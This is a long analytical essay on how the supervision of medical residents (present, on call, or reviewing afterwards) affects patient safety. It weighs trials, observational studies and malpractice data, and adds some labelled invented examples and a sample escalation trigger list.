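Even a conscientious committee will find it easier to promote a resident than to demote one. Promotion pleases the resident, reduces the attendings' work and rarely leads to an appeal. Demotion requires more supervision from the same busy attendings, and the resident has a strong reason to contest it. The two possible mistakes also harm different people. A resident whom the committee wrongly holds back can complain, but most of the patients whom a wrongly promoted resident will harm have not yet been admitted and cannot object to the decision.

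The reporting rules also favor keeping the existing level. If a surgery resident beyond the first year has had no assessments for an EPA in six months, the American Board of Surgery tells the committee to enter the previous level again and record zero assessments. This avoids penalizing a resident for a rotation in another department, but a skill can fade while the recorded level stays the same.

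The small number of cases makes demotion harder still. Suppose nine in ten residents at a given level are good and make a serious error in 5% of cases, while the rest are weak and make one in 20%. A good resident has a 9% chance of making two or more serious errors in ten cases, and a weak one has a 62% chance. A resident with two or more errors therefore has about a 45% chance of being weak. A committee that wants proof before acting won't demote her, since she is still slightly more likely to be good.

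That caution is right when a committee is considering dismissal, but it is a mistake when the decision is about supervision. A 45% chance that a resident makes errors four times as often as she should is enough reason to put an attending in the room for her next ten cases. Programs can make this easier by treating a change in supervision as an ordinary clinical precaution, separate from discipline. They can also let permissions expire, as Ten Cate and Taylor recommend, so that the committee needs recent evidence to keep a resident at a level as well as to remove her from it. This approach requires more observation, including of residents who were competent all along.

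## Patient safety when the supervisor is present

A committee that keeps a resident under direct supervision assumes that the supervisor's presence protects patients. This is hard to test because attendings mostly choose when to stay, and they tend to stay with the patients most likely to do badly. One group of researchers avoided this problem by randomly assigning supervision for rounds on a medical ward.

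### A randomized trial on ward rounds

Finn, Metlay and colleagues (2018), in *Effect of Increased Inpatient Attending Physician Supervision on Medical Errors, Patient Safety*, studied 22 attendings for nine months on the general medical service of a large academic medical center. Each attending worked under two arrangements, in random order. Under increased supervision, the attending joined the residents' morning work rounds on patients already in the hospital. Under standard supervision, the attending was available but did not join those rounds, and met the residents later in the day to discuss the same patients. Attendings directly supervised the care of new admissions under both arrangements.

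The trial covered 1,259 patients and 5,772 patient-days (one patient-day is one patient in the hospital for one day). Research nurses searched medical records, incident reports and pharmacy records for possible errors. Physicians then classified these without knowing which supervision arrangement had applied. The researchers also timed 161 work rounds and surveyed the doctors.

| Measure | Attending available | Attending on rounds |
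|---|---|---|
| Errors per 1,000 patient-days (95% interval) | 107.6 (85.8 to 133.7) | 91.1 (76.9 to 104.0) |
| Mean time discussing established patients | 202 minutes | 202 minutes |
| Time interns spoke | 64 minutes | 55 minutes |
| Interns who felt efficient | 73% | 55% |
| Interns who felt autonomous | 91% | 72% |
| More senior residents who felt autonomous | 97% | 58% |
| Attendings who rated the quality of care highly | 80% | 100% |

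The error rate was 15% lower with the attending on rounds, but the difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.21). A rough calculation from the two published intervals puts the true effect between about 35% fewer errors and 11% more. The trial therefore can't rule out a reduction of about a third, which would be a major improvement for a hospital. News reports overstated the result when they mostly presented it as evidence that closer supervision doesn't reduce errors. To have a good chance of detecting a true reduction of 15%, the trial would have needed roughly five times as many patient-days.

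The trial does, however, make it unlikely that an attending's presence on these rounds prevents half of all errors. More than 90 errors per 1,000 patient-days still occurred when the attending joined rounds. Many errors on a ward happen in the afternoon or at night, after rounds have ended.

The trial also tested the effect of adding some attending presence to already substantial supervision. Every patient had an attending who had supervised the admission and who discussed the case each day. The trial therefore provides no evidence about residents whose attending never sees the patient.

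The choice of outcome may have hidden part of the benefit. Finn and colleagues counted preventable adverse events and near misses together, so an attending who caught an error before it injured the patient would not have lowered the total. Counting only injuries would measure this protection better, but injuries are less common, so a trial of this size would have been even less likely to detect a difference.

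The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors, notes that the trial was run at a single center whose program emphasizes resident autonomy. Residents there may be more used to checking their own work than residents elsewhere. Taking the attending off rounds might do more harm in a program where residents expect the attending to find the mistakes.

The effects on the residents were clearer. Interns spoke for nine minutes less, a drop of 14%, although rounds took just as long. Residents felt less autonomous, but the trial did not test whether they learned less. Attendings thought care was better when they took part, but they were rating their own contribution.

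### Operations with and without the attending scrubbed

Surgical studies are far larger, but they lack random assignment. The best-known ones use records from US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) hospitals, where a nurse notes whether the attending "scrubbed", meaning washed and gowned to take part in the operation.

Oliver, Kunac and colleagues (2022), in *Association between operative autonomy of surgical residents and patient outcomes*, analyzed 1,319,020 operations from July 2004 to September 2019. Residents did 138,750 without a scrubbed attending, attendings did 308,724 without a resident, and the two worked together on the rest. The researchers matched each resident-only operation with one from another group by procedure, year, emergency status, inpatient status, and the patient's age, sex, race, general health, ability to function and other illnesses.

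Patients did about as well when residents operated without a scrubbed attending as when attendings operated, either with a resident or alone. Across 137,749 pairs comparing these residents with residents and attendings operating together, the odds ratio was 1.03 for death within 30 days (95% interval 0.97 to 1.11) and 0.97 for complications (0.95 to 1.00). Across 101,130 pairs comparing them with attendings operating alone, the ratios were 1.03 for death and 1.01 for complications. Residents took a median of 80 minutes, compared with 70 for attendings. Oliver and colleagues concluded that efforts to increase autonomy are "both safe and needed".

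However, in a large sample of non-emergency operations from the same database, an attending who was not scrubbed was still in the operating room, watching, in 91% of cases and elsewhere in the surgical suite in the other 9%. Most of these residents were therefore under direct supervision by ACGME's definition. The VA studies are good evidence about the difference between having a scrubbed attending and having one who would first have to wash and put on a gown, but very weak evidence about operating with the attending at home.

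### How the choice of cases distorts the comparison

Attendings give easier cases to residents they trust. This can make unsupervised care look safer than supervised care even when supervision helps every patient, as in this invented example of 1,000 operations:

| | Routine cases | Difficult cases | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attending present | 2 complications in 100 (2%) | 40 in 400 (10%) | 42 in 500 (8.4%) |
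| Resident alone | 12 complications in 400 (3%) | 15 in 100 (15%) | 27 in 500 (5.4%) |

Working alone raises the risk of complications by half in both routine and non-routine cases. Yet residents working alone have an overall complication rate about a third lower than supervised residents, because most of their cases are routine.

Comparing routine cases only with routine cases, and difficult ones only with difficult ones, solves the problem here. Matching does the same with real patients if the records contain whatever made the attending stay, but often they don't. An attending may have scrubbed because a scan showed a tumor close to a large artery, or because the resident had struggled the week before. Oliver and colleagues matched patients and procedures but not residents' ability, so the residents operating without a scrubbed attending were presumably the ones attendings trusted most.

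The example also shows that adding an attending and removing one can have effects of different sizes. There would have been 9 fewer complications if the attending had joined the 500 operations that residents did alone, and 21 more if the attending had left the other 500. A matched study like Oliver's estimates only the first effect, because matches are found for the cases that attendings chose to hand over. A program that wants to give residents more autonomy needs an estimate of the second.

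In *Patient Surgical Outcomes When Surgery Residents Are the Primary Surgeon*, Kashner, Greenberg and colleagues studied 862,425 non-emergency VA operations with a resident as the primary surgeon. The attending was scrubbed in 85% of them. Before adjustment, death and complication rates were higher when the attending was scrubbed. Patients died in 1.5% of those operations, compared with 1.2% of the others, and had complications in 9.1%, compared with 6.4%. But the operations with scrubbed attendings were also more complex, averaging 19.0 on a standard scale of surgical work, compared with 13.6 for the others.

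After adjustment for the operation, the patient, the hospital and the resident's year of training, the result reversed. Kashner and colleagues estimated what would have happened if the scrubbed attendings had not scrubbed:

| Outcome within 30 days | Actual rate per 1,000 operations | Estimated increase without scrubbing (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 14.5 | 2.0 (0.04 to 4.3) |
| Cases with complications | 90.5 | 6.5 (1.6 to 11.4) |
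| Readmissions | 67.8 | 10.9 (7.0 to 15.1) |

The estimated number of lives saved across the VA over 15 years is 13,700, but the interval runs from 270 to 28,800. The evidence for fewer readmissions is much stronger.

This finding is compatible with Oliver's. Attendings may be good at choosing which operations they can safely watch without scrubbing in, so scrubbing in for those would add little, but stepping back from the others would do harm. A smaller VA study of 109,707 core general surgery operations fits this explanation. Attendings stayed unscrubbed for 13% of inguinal hernia repairs but only 4% of partial colectomies. In matched pairs, complications were equally common with and without a scrubbed attending (7%), but in a regression on the whole sample, the odds of complications were 12% higher without one.

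Kashner's estimate depends on the adjustment having captured every important difference, and the urology results cast doubt on that. Deaths in urology were more common when the attending scrubbed, even after adjustment, but scrubbing seems unlikely to have caused them. More likely, attendings scrubbed for patients who were sicker in ways the records missed, or joined operations that were already going badly, which would count as scrubbed cases. Either would make scrubbing look less useful than it is, so the true benefit across all specialties could be larger than the estimate. The estimated benefit was greatest in thoracic, vascular and orthopedic surgery.

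### When the supervisor leaves the operating room

British hospitals allow a sharper comparison because the consultant (the British term for an attending) is sometimes not in the operating room. *Association between surgeon experience, level of supervision, and outcomes after hip fracture* (Goh, Png and colleagues, 2026) followed patients aged 60 and over at 77 hospitals for four months after hip fracture surgery. Residents performed 8,309 of the operations with a consultant in the room and 3,056 without one.

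Deaths were about equally common in the two groups after adjustment (hazard ratio 1.01, 95% interval 0.88 to 1.16). On several other measures, patients did better without the consultant. Patients of unsupervised residents had fewer reoperations (1.7% versus 3.3% for supervised residents), less acute kidney injury (1.8% versus 5.0%) and fewer chest infections (6.7% versus 11.2%). All three differences remained significant after adjustment.

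A consultant's presence in the operating room does not cause chest infections, so these differences almost certainly come from the choice of patients, and Goh and colleagues also point to selection. Patients of supervised residents were more likely to have kidney failure before the operation (9.3% compared with 6.1%) or an illness that was a constant threat to life. The implausible benefit of the consultant's absence remained after the researchers adjusted for known risks of this kind. If selection can still produce a false benefit this large, it could also hide a real harm, so the equal death rates are less reassuring than they look.

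*Comparing Early and Long-Term Outcomes of “Truly Autonomous” Senior Resident-Led with Consultant-Led* (Kumar, Rao and colleagues, 2026) studied heart surgery at Royal Papworth Hospital in Cambridge, where residents may operate without a scrubbed consultant in the last months of training. In 803 such operations, 0.7% of patients died in the hospital, compared with 3.1% of all the consultants' patients. Among consultants' patients matched to the residents' on a standard score of surgical risk, 1.5% died. That was 12 deaths, compared with 6 among the residents' patients, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

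But residents had started 917 operations on their own. In 114 of them, or one in eight, a consultant scrubbed in partway through because of a complication or to help the operation along, and Kumar and colleagues left these out of the autonomous group. The remaining 803 are therefore the operations that went well enough for nobody to step in. If 8 of the 114 patients had died, the death rate for all 917 operations would have been 1.5%, the same as the consultants'. To judge a policy of letting residents start alone, researchers need to count every operation they started alone, including those a consultant later joined.

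Selection can also work against unsupervised residents. At a hospital in Kenya, consultants took part in all the elective operations, while residents handled emergencies with little supervision, according to *Operative Exposure of a Surgical Trainee at a Tertiary Hospital in Kenya*. The sickest patients had the least experienced surgeons, a pattern the Libby Zion grand jury criticized in New York. A simple comparison of supervised and unsupervised operations at the Kenyan hospital would make the lack of supervision look more dangerous than it is.

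### Bedside procedures and the systematic reviews

A supervisor's presence should matter most when harm can happen in seconds and the supervisor can prevent it by physically intervening, as when a resident places a needle or a breathing tube. Many ward errors, however, are wrong orders that someone can still correct an hour later.

A 2016 meta-analysis found that direct supervision of doctors doing invasive procedures other than surgery was associated with about two-thirds fewer complications (risk ratio 0.33, 95% interval 0.24 to 0.46), with similar results across studies. For surgery, direct supervision was associated with about a third fewer deaths (risk ratio 0.68, 95% interval 0.50 to 0.93). The reviewers rated both results as moderate-quality evidence. The difference for procedures is probably too large to be explained only by which patients were supervised, especially as supervisors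 tend to stay for the harder ones. It could still overstate the benefit of supervision if some hospitals introduced new training or equipment at the same time.

Earlier reviews are less specific. Farnan and colleagues (2012) searched the literature from 1966 to 2010, found 24 controlled studies of supervision, and concluded that closer supervision was associated with better outcomes for patients and for residents' education. *A systematic review* (2013), an independent appraisal of their work, advised caution about that conclusion because the studies were of limited quality and the search might have missed others.

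*A systematic review of the effects of residency training on patient outcomes* (van der Leeuw, Lombarts et al., 2012) covered 97 studies, most of them observational. Of the 43 that compared residents' patients with those of faculty, 31 found no significant difference, though in 12 of those 31 residents took significantly longer to operate. Three studies found worse results for faculty, which the reviewers attributed to selection.

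Van der Leeuw and colleagues say that 16 of the studies highlight the need for supervision, but only two of these found worse outcomes for unsupervised residents. The others found that supervised residents did about as well as faculty, which can't show what supervision contributed, because the same residents might have done as well without it. Two studies, one in intensive care and one in anesthesiology, are more useful because they reported better outcomes after a department introduced supervision.

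Later reviews have not settled the matter. A 2017 review of supervision across the health professions found that it improved compliance with recommended care, but few studies found a direct effect on patients' health. For hip and knee replacements, *Association of resident training with complication risk in total hip and knee* pooled nine studies with 51,442 patients and found a similar complication rate whether or not a resident took part (risk ratio 1.07, 95% interval 0.97 to 1.19). Its estimate for deaths was too imprecise to be very useful, ranging from 21% fewer to about twice as many. Such results can reassure a patient who learns that a resident will be involved, but a program can't use them to decide when the attending may leave.

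### The cost to later patients

The main objection to requiring a supervisor's presence at all times, even if it protects patients a little, is that residents would learn less and their future patients would get worse care. Kunac, Oliver and colleagues (2021), in *General surgical resident operative autonomy vs patient outcomes*, report that residents' autonomy in surgery has declined steadily and that faculty find residents less prepared for independent practice. In the VA data, the odds that an attending scrubbed rose by about 5% a year. Deaths fell over the same period, but surgery was improving in many other ways.

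The best evidence that doctors' training affects their later patients comes from obstetrics. Asch (2009), in *Evaluating Residency Programs by Whether They Produce Good Doctors*, describes a study of 4.9 million deliveries in Florida and New York between 1992 and 2007. The 4,124 obstetricians had trained at 107 residency programs. The researchers sorted the programs into fifths by how often their graduates' patients had major maternal complications, such as hemorrhage and infection. After the researchers adjusted for the patients, the hospitals and the doctors' experience, the complication rate was 10.3% for graduates of the best fifth of programs and 13.6% for graduates of the worst.

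Some of this gap would appear by chance, since the researchers grouped the programs by the same outcome they then compared, and each program had only about 39 graduates in the study. But programs whose graduates had low rates of one complication also tended to have low rates of others, which chance would not produce so consistently.

Better programs may also attract better doctors. Asch and colleagues checked this with scores on the national licensing exams, which doctors typically take around the start of residency. They had complete scores for 74% of the obstetricians, and adjusting for them hardly changed the rankings. This is some evidence against that explanation, but an exam is a poor measure of how well someone will handle a difficult birth, and a program that chooses residents by interview may be selecting for that ability.

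The study did not measure supervision, so a program in the worst fifth might have supervised its residents too closely, too loosely or just badly. It does show that the stakes could be high. The average obstetrician in the data handled about 1,190 deliveries, over which a gap of 3.3 percentage points amounts to 39 major complications. If constant supervision accounted for a tenth of that gap, each graduate would cause about four extra complications, and the extra supervision would have to prevent at least four during residency to offset them. At the rate Kashner and colleagues estimated for scrubbed attendings, that would take around 600 operations.

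This comparison across two specialties is rough, and a tear during childbirth is not equivalent to a death after heart surgery. The figure of a tenth is also a guess. Van der Leeuw and colleagues found only one study that linked training to outcomes in later practice, the one used here. These studies don't provide the number needed to tell whether close supervision prevents more deaths than it causes.

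Some patients seem to be harmed because their doctors are still learning after residency. NEJM Clinician, a research digest for doctors, summarizes a study of 6.7 million deliveries in which the risk of a complication was 15% in an obstetrician's first year after residency and fell afterwards. Doctors could have done some of that learning earlier, with a supervisor nearby to limit the harm.

An attending's presence conflicts less with the resident's autonomy when the attending leaves the work to the resident, as the unscrubbed VA attendings mostly did. The resident makes the decisions and does the operation, and the attending can still see trouble without waiting for the resident to report it. This is harder on rounds, where interns talked less once an attending joined, and it saves the attending no time.

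## Patient safety when the supervisor is on call

An attending at home can't see when a patient is in trouble. Her supervision protects the patient only if the resident notices that something is wrong, decides to call, reaches her, and gets useful help in time. If any of these steps fails, the patient depends on the resident alone.

The chances of success at each step multiply, so if each of the four steps works 90% of the time, all four work only about 66% of the time (0.9 to the power 4). Strengthening one step also achieves little while another is weak. If residents notice only 70% of serious problems, a rule about when they must call won't help with the other 30%, even if they always follow it, unless someone else at the bedside speaks up.

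### Noticing the problem

Malpractice claims are a useful source on failed supervision because insurers keep detailed files on them. For *Medical Errors Involving Trainees* (2007), Singh, Thomas and colleagues had physicians review random samples of closed claims from five American insurers. The reviewers judged that an error had injured the patient in 889 cases. A trainee had played at least a moderately important part in 240 of them (27%), and a third of those 240 patients died. The errors dated from 1979 to 2001.

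Lack of supervision contributed to 54% of the cases involving trainees and 7% of the others. Most doctors in the second group presumably had no supervisor, which would explain some of the difference. The 54% is more informative than the comparison, but it may be too high because the reviewers knew that the patient had been harmed, which makes an attending's absence look worse.

The reviewers attributed 82% of these supervision failures to attendings alone and another 12% to attendings and senior residents together. The published figures don't separate attendings who failed to respond from those whom nobody called. Only four cases involved poor telephone communication between a trainee and an attending, so calls that went wrong were apparently a small part of the problem.

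The claims also suggest why residents may not realize they need help. In 139 cases the trainee lacked the necessary skill or knowledge, and in 48% of those the main task was making a diagnosis. One surgical resident, for example, missed a bile leak after an abdominal operation. A resident who makes that mistake thinks the patient is recovering normally and so has no reason to call anyone. On-call supervision is weakest against such errors, and the Libby Zion case may have involved one.

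Supervision may have improved since then. Singh and colleagues found supervision problems in 61% of the trainee cases from 1993 or earlier and 47% of the later ones. But *An Examination of Medical Malpractice Claims Involving Physician Trainees* (Myers, Gartland and colleagues, 2020), which studied claims closed between 2012 and 2016, still found that procedures were common in trainee claims and often coincided with inadequate supervision. The study covered 581 trainee claims, 62 of them from emergency departments, according to *ED a High Risk Setting for Physician Trainees*. In that article, Myers points out that a trainee's attending may not be in the hospital.

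Neither study can show how often on-call supervision fails. Claims files leave out the nights when the resident called and the patient recovered, as well as injured patients who never made a claim.

### Deciding to call

A resident who has noticed a problem may still hesitate to call. *Preserving professional credibility* (Kennedy, Regehr and colleagues, 2009) examines how trainees at three Canadian teaching hospitals decide whether to call. The participants were 31 attendings, 57 residents, 28 medical students and 8 nurses. The researchers combined observation with video-case interviews, as in their study of how supervisors judge trainees.

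When deciding whether to ask a supervisor for help, trainees considered how important the clinical question was and whether it fell within their own role. But they also considered whether the supervisor was available and approachable, how much they wanted to be independent, and how asking might affect their evaluation. They believed that asking too often, or about the wrong things, would damage their credibility.

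Some trainees protected that credibility by making a plan before calling, which is good practice because it gives the attending something to correct. Others built a case for why the question mattered, chose carefully whom to ask, or waited for a good moment. Waiting is harmless for a question about next week's medication, but a resident who waits while a patient's blood pressure is falling at two in the morning may lose the time in which treatment would have worked. *'It's a Cultural Expectation...'* (2009), a companion paper by the same researchers, describes trainees as reluctant to ask for help unless they believe it is absolutely necessary.

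The fear of losing credibility has some basis, since the emergency faculty whom Santen and colleagues interviewed were more likely to trust residents who seemed confident. The review *Supervised workplace learning in postgraduate training* found that residents seek help more readily when supervisors are approachable and explain clearly when to call. Supervisors discourage calls by showing impatience, mentioning how busy they are, or complaining about earlier calls. This discouragement may matter only when it is unclear whether a resident needs to call, which is a good reason to specify more of the situations that require a call.

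Differences in rank add to the difficulty. MDedge's *Explicit Guidelines Improve Resident-Attending Communication* describes an earlier review of 444 malpractice claims that found 60 cases in which a communication breakdown harmed a surgical patient. A difference in status between the two people contributed to 74% of the breakdowns, and uncertainty about who should communicate contributed to 58%.

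The ACGME requires programs to provide a psychologically safe environment, in which people can ask for help and admit mistakes "without fear of humiliation". The requirement is sound but hard to enforce, because there is no record of the tone an attending takes with a resident at three in the morning.

### Written triggers

With a written list of escalation triggers, residents don't have to decide in every case whether to call the supervisor. The best evidence on such lists comes from the surgical services of four Harvard teaching hospitals, where researchers measured how often residents called before and after the hospitals adopted one.

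In the first study, *Communication practices on 4 Harvard surgical services* (2009), researchers asked residents on randomly chosen services whether any of a set of critical events had occurred, and whether they had told the attending. Residents had not told the attending about 26 of the 80 events (33%). They thought 61 of the 80 (76%) did not require a call to keep the patient safe. Yet when they talked to the attending, the conversation changed the patient's treatment in 18 of 54 cases (33%). The residents said every attending they contacted was receptive.

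Residents may well misjudge when they need help, as some have concluded from these figures, but the totals don't prove it. Residents thought a call was necessary for 19 events, and the attending changed the treatment in 18, so nearly all the changes could have come from those 19. Settling the question would require knowing how often the attending changed the treatment after a call that the resident had thought unnecessary.

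If the 26 unreported events were like the reported ones, attendings would have changed the treatment in about nine of them. The true number was probably lower, because residents were presumably more likely to call about the worst problems. Some of the changes might not have helped the patient, although an experienced surgeon's changes are likely to help more often than they harm.

The chiefs of surgery then agreed on a list of triggers for calling the attending, which included admission, discharge, transfer into or out of intensive care, cardiac arrest, an unplanned breathing tube or blood transfusion, a significant neurological change, and a medication error that needed treatment. A resident's concern, or a request from a nurse or another physician, was also enough. Residents received the list on a pocket card, with periodic reminders. CRICO's *Surgery Algorithm* gives the card's main message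 as "if you have to check the card, call the attending".

Arriaga, Elbardissi and colleagues (2011), in *A Policy-based Intervention for the Reduction of Communication Breakdowns*, repeated the measurements after the change. Residents now passed on all but one of 47 critical events (a 2% failure rate). The share of weekend patients who went more than 24 hours without a visit from an attending fell from 61% to 33%.

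The fall from 33% to 2% is far too large to be chance, even though the true rate after the policy could still be as high as about 10%. But the study had no comparison group of hospitals without the list, so some of the improvement may have come from the attention the project brought to the subject. The researchers also relied on residents to report the critical events. A resident who never noticed a patient's decline could not have reported it, so the study tests the decision to call, not the ability to notice a decline. The published results did not include injuries or deaths. The policy very probably made residents call more often and probably made patients somewhat safer.

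### Reaching the supervisor and getting useful help

Calling the attending helps only if she answers and can do enough from where she is. Kerlin, Small and colleagues (2013), in *A Randomized Trial of Nighttime Physician Staffing in an Intensive Care Unit*, tested whether patients do better when the attending is already in the unit. The trial ran for a year in a 24-bed medical intensive care unit at the University of Pennsylvania, where three residents were on duty every night.

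The researchers randomly assigned whole weeks to one of two arrangements. In some weeks, an intensivist (a fully qualified specialist in intensive care) stayed in the unit from 7 p.m. to 7 a.m. and examined new and deteriorating patients in person. In the others, the residents could telephone the daytime intensivists and fellows. The results for 1,598 patients were as follows:

| Outcome | Intensivist in the unit | Telephone cover | Relative risk (95% interval) |
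|---|---|---|---|
| Died in intensive care | 19% | 18% | 1.07 (0.90 to 1.28) |
| Died in the hospital | 25% | 23% | 1.08 (0.93 to 1.25) |
| Went home from the hospital | 39% | 40% | 0.95 (0.85 to 1.07) |
| Returned to intensive care within 48 hours | 5% | 3% | 1.56 (0.84 to 2.89) |

Patients stayed in intensive care for about the same time under both arrangements. The intensivist's presence also did not shorten stays for the sickest patients or for those admitted in summer, when the residents were least experienced. This is good evidence that telephone cover worked about as well in this unit. The intensivist's presence may still have had a modest benefit, since the confidence interval for deaths in intensive care includes a reduction of 10%, or about 18 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients.

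However, the telephone arrangement included escalation triggers, because the unit expected residents to review every new admission and critical event with a fellow or an intensivist within an hour. On a typical night, the intensivists at home received two calls and the fellows another two. The trial supports telephone cover with compulsory calls, but it doesn't show that residents can safely decide for themselves when to call.

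The patients had also spent the day under close specialist care, so this trial, like the Finn trial of ward rounds, tested adding supervision where there was already a good deal of it. Kerlin and colleagues cite an observational study in which units with intensivists at night had lower death rates only if intensivists did not routinely care for patients during the day. They also suggest that a night intensivist who is new to the patients may disrupt their care, which could offset some of the benefit.

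A supervisor in the building can still be hard to reach if several people need her at once. In American operating rooms, one anesthesiologist often directs care for several overlapping operations, while a different clinician stays with each patient. Suppose each operation needs the anesthesiologist in person 10% of the time, independently of the others. When one patient needs her, the chance that another does too is 10% if she covers two operations and 27% (1 − 0.9³) if she covers four.

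In *Association of Anesthesiologist Staffing Ratio With Surgical Patient Morbidity and Mortality*, Burns and colleagues (2022) examined 578,815 major operations at 23 American hospitals. They used anesthesiologists' sign-in and sign-out times to calculate how many operations each was covering on average, then matched similar patients and operations. The outcome was death within 30 days or any of six kinds of major complication.

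| Average number of operations covered | Death or major complication | Adjusted odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| More than 1, up to 2 | 5.06% | Comparison group |
| More than 2, up to 3 | 5.25% | 1.04 (1.01 to 1.08) |
| More than 3, up to 4 | 5.75% | 1.15 (1.09 to 1.21) |

The lowest and highest groups in the table differ by about seven patients per 1,000. That is a small difference for one patient but a large one across the millions who have surgery under such arrangements.

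The study concentrated on anesthesiologists supervising certified registered nurse anesthetists, who are nurses with advanced training in anesthesia, and included few residents, according to University of Michigan's *Surgery risks go up depending upon the anesthesiologist’s workload*. Residents would probably need help more often, so a supervisor's workload might affect their patients more, but the study didn't test this.

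Selection could distort the result in either direction. Sachin Kheterpal, an anesthesiologist at Michigan, says anesthesiologists should cover four rooms only when it seems safe. If they follow that advice, patients in the highest group were at lower risk than the records show, and the true harm is greater than the estimate. But anesthesiologists may also cover more rooms when the whole hospital is short of staff, and other shortages could then have caused some of the complications.

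Weekend admissions offer much weaker evidence about access to supervisors. Ricciardi, Nelson and colleagues (2014), in *Is the presence of medical trainees associated with increased mortality*, expected residents to make weekends safer. But in records of about 26 million non-elective admissions in the United States, hospitals with 27 or more trainees had higher odds of death than hospitals with none, by 5% for weekday admissions and 17% for weekend admissions.

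The researchers did not measure supervision, so their findings do not show that residents working without attendings caused the larger weekend gap in deaths at hospitals with many trainees. They knew how many trainees each hospital employed, including dental trainees, but not whether a trainee had treated a particular patient or whether an attending was there. Hospitals with many trainees also tend to receive the most seriously ill patients, and billing records capture severity poorly. Sicker patients would raise deaths on weekdays too, but if the weekend patients at these hospitals were especially sick, that could explain the extra gap. Slower weekend access to scans and procedures could also explain it.

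### A trigger list for one night

Suppose a second-year resident covers 40 patients on medical wards overnight while the attending is on call at home. Penn Medicine's *Housestaff Escalation Protocol*, a list for surgical patients, separates events that require immediate notification from those that require timely notification. The example below uses those two categories and adds a third for events that can wait.

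| When to call | What has happened |
|---|---|
| Immediately, once emergency treatment has started | Cardiac arrest, a call to the emergency response team, a move to intensive care, systolic blood pressure below 90 that does not recover with initial treatment, a problem the resident can't manage |
| Within an hour | A new admission, new confusion or weakness, a rising need for oxygen, an unplanned transfusion, a medication error that needs treatment, a request from a nurse or the patient's family |
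| Before acting | Sending a patient home, moving a patient out of intensive care |
| In the morning | A mild fever in a stable patient already on antibiotics, a slightly low potassium level that the resident has corrected |

Penn Medicine puts a trainee's feeling that a case is too complicated in its second group. The example moves it to the first because a resident who is out of her depth with a sick patient shouldn't have an hour to think about it. That trigger still depends on the resident knowing her limits, unlike a blood pressure below 90, for which a nurse who has the same list can call if the resident doesn't. The row for actions that need approval follows CRICO (2021), which asks residents to discuss discharges and transfers out of intensive care with the attending and get agreement first.

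The list also needs a rule for when the attending doesn't answer. The resident might call twice in ten minutes and then call a named backup, or call the emergency team at once if the patient can't wait.

How long the list should be depends on the balance between missed calls and needless ones. Suppose that over 100 nights the attending's help would make a real difference 50 times. These invented figures compare three policies:

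| Policy | Total calls | Needed calls made | Needed calls missed | Needless calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The resident decides | 60 | 30 | 20 | 30 |
| The list above, plus the resident's judgment | 150 | 45 | 5 | 105 |
| A call for any abnormal reading | 500 | 48 | 2 | 452 |

The list catches 15 more problems than the resident's judgment alone but adds 75 needless calls, or five for each extra problem caught. Calling for any abnormal reading catches three more problems than the list but adds another 347 needless calls, or about 116 for each. By this calculation alone, a program should adopt the list if it considers a missed call 50 times as bad as a needless one, and require a call for any abnormal reading if it considers a missed call 200 times as bad.

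Needless calls do harm beyond the time they take. An attending who wakes five times a night is likely to become slower and less patient, and residents who hear the impatience may start to call less often. The Harvard hospitals were far from that point, since attendings there changed the plan after about a third of calls. Programs with similar figures can probably add triggers for calling without causing this problem.

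A program can check its list of call triggers by picking nights at random and asking the attending the next morning which events she would have wanted to hear about. If she keeps naming events that are not on the list, the list is too short. If the events are on the list but the resident didn't call, the program needs to find out why, because adding triggers won't help.

Surgeons have also worried about the effect on training. A commentary in The Hospitalist presents the Harvard policy as an example of the general difficulty of combining graded autonomy with safe care. A compulsory call limits a resident's independence, but much less than an attending's constant presence. The resident can still examine the patient, diagnose the problem and plan a treatment before calling, and the attending can ask for that plan before offering one.

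## Patient safety when care is reviewed afterwards

An attending who first hears about a patient the next morning cannot prevent what happened overnight, but she can still change any treatment that is continuing. If the resident chose the wrong antibiotic at midnight, she can switch it at eight, after a dose or two. If he punctured an artery, she can only help to repair it. She can also use the case to teach him, and after enough cases she may notice a mistake that he keeps making.

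Unlike help from an on-call supervisor, after-the-fact review doesn't depend on the resident realizing that something is wrong. An attending who rereads a brain scan may see a bleed that the resident missed. This helps the patient only if the review happens before the harm is done and someone can still reach the patient.

### Overnight radiology

The best measurements come from radiology. In many teaching hospitals, a resident reads the scans that emergency doctors order at night and issues a preliminary report, which those doctors act on. Hours later, an attending reads the same scans and issues the final report. Radiologists call any difference between the two reports a discrepancy. The attending isn't always right. *Clinical impact of diagnostic imaging discrepancy by radiology trainees* (Friedman, Merman and Chopra, 2013) cites earlier work in which residents' error rate outside normal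 hours was lower than the rate at which fully qualified radiologists disagreed with each other.

*Accuracy of Provisional Reports by Radiology Residents on Call* (Dean, Qadi and colleagues, 2026) compared residents' and consultants' reports on 993 overnight CT and MRI scans from three weeks in 2022 in Nottingham, England. The reports differed for 144 scans (14.5%). For 56 scans (5.6%), the difference could have changed the patient's care, and for 18 of those (1.8% of the total) it was major, meaning the resident had missed something critical. In 45 of the 56, the resident had not mentioned the finding at all.

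Other hospitals report very different rates. *Understanding Radiology Discrepancies*, a study of 1,250 CT scans, reports a rate of 14%, while Mellnick, Raptis and colleagues (2016) report 1.4% in *On-Call Radiology Resident Discrepancies*. The table below adds three more sources: *Radiology resident preliminary reporting in an independent call environment* (Weinberg, Richter and colleagues, 2015); *How are our residents doing on trauma tonight?* (2021), which covers injured patients; and *The Clinical Impact of Resident-attending Discrepancies in On-call Radiology Reporting*, from a residency program in St. Louis.

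| Study | Residents' work | What attendings changed |
|---|---|---|
| Dean and colleagues | 993 CT and MRI scans | 14.5% any discrepancy, 5.6% could have changed care |
| Mellnick and colleagues | 153,420 examinations | 1.4% any discrepancy, 0.007% critical |
| Weinberg and colleagues | 135,902 scored reports, including X-rays and ultrasound | 1.7% major discrepancy |
| *How are our residents doing on trauma tonight?* | 6,063 reports on 1,214 patients | 34.5% any change of wording, none of high clinical significance |
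| *The Clinical Impact of Resident-attending Discrepancies* | 1,482 discrepancies | 44.6% of discrepancies, or 0.62% of all examinations, changed care |

Much of this variation comes from what the researchers counted. The trauma study used software that flagged any change in the text. Weinberg and colleagues included plain X-rays, which had fewer major discrepancies (1.4%) than MRI scans (3.7%). The most useful figure for patients is probably the share of examinations after which care changed. In St. Louis that was about one in 160, and the most common change was another scan. Only 50 of the 1,482 discrepancies led to surgery or another procedure.

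### The cost of the delay

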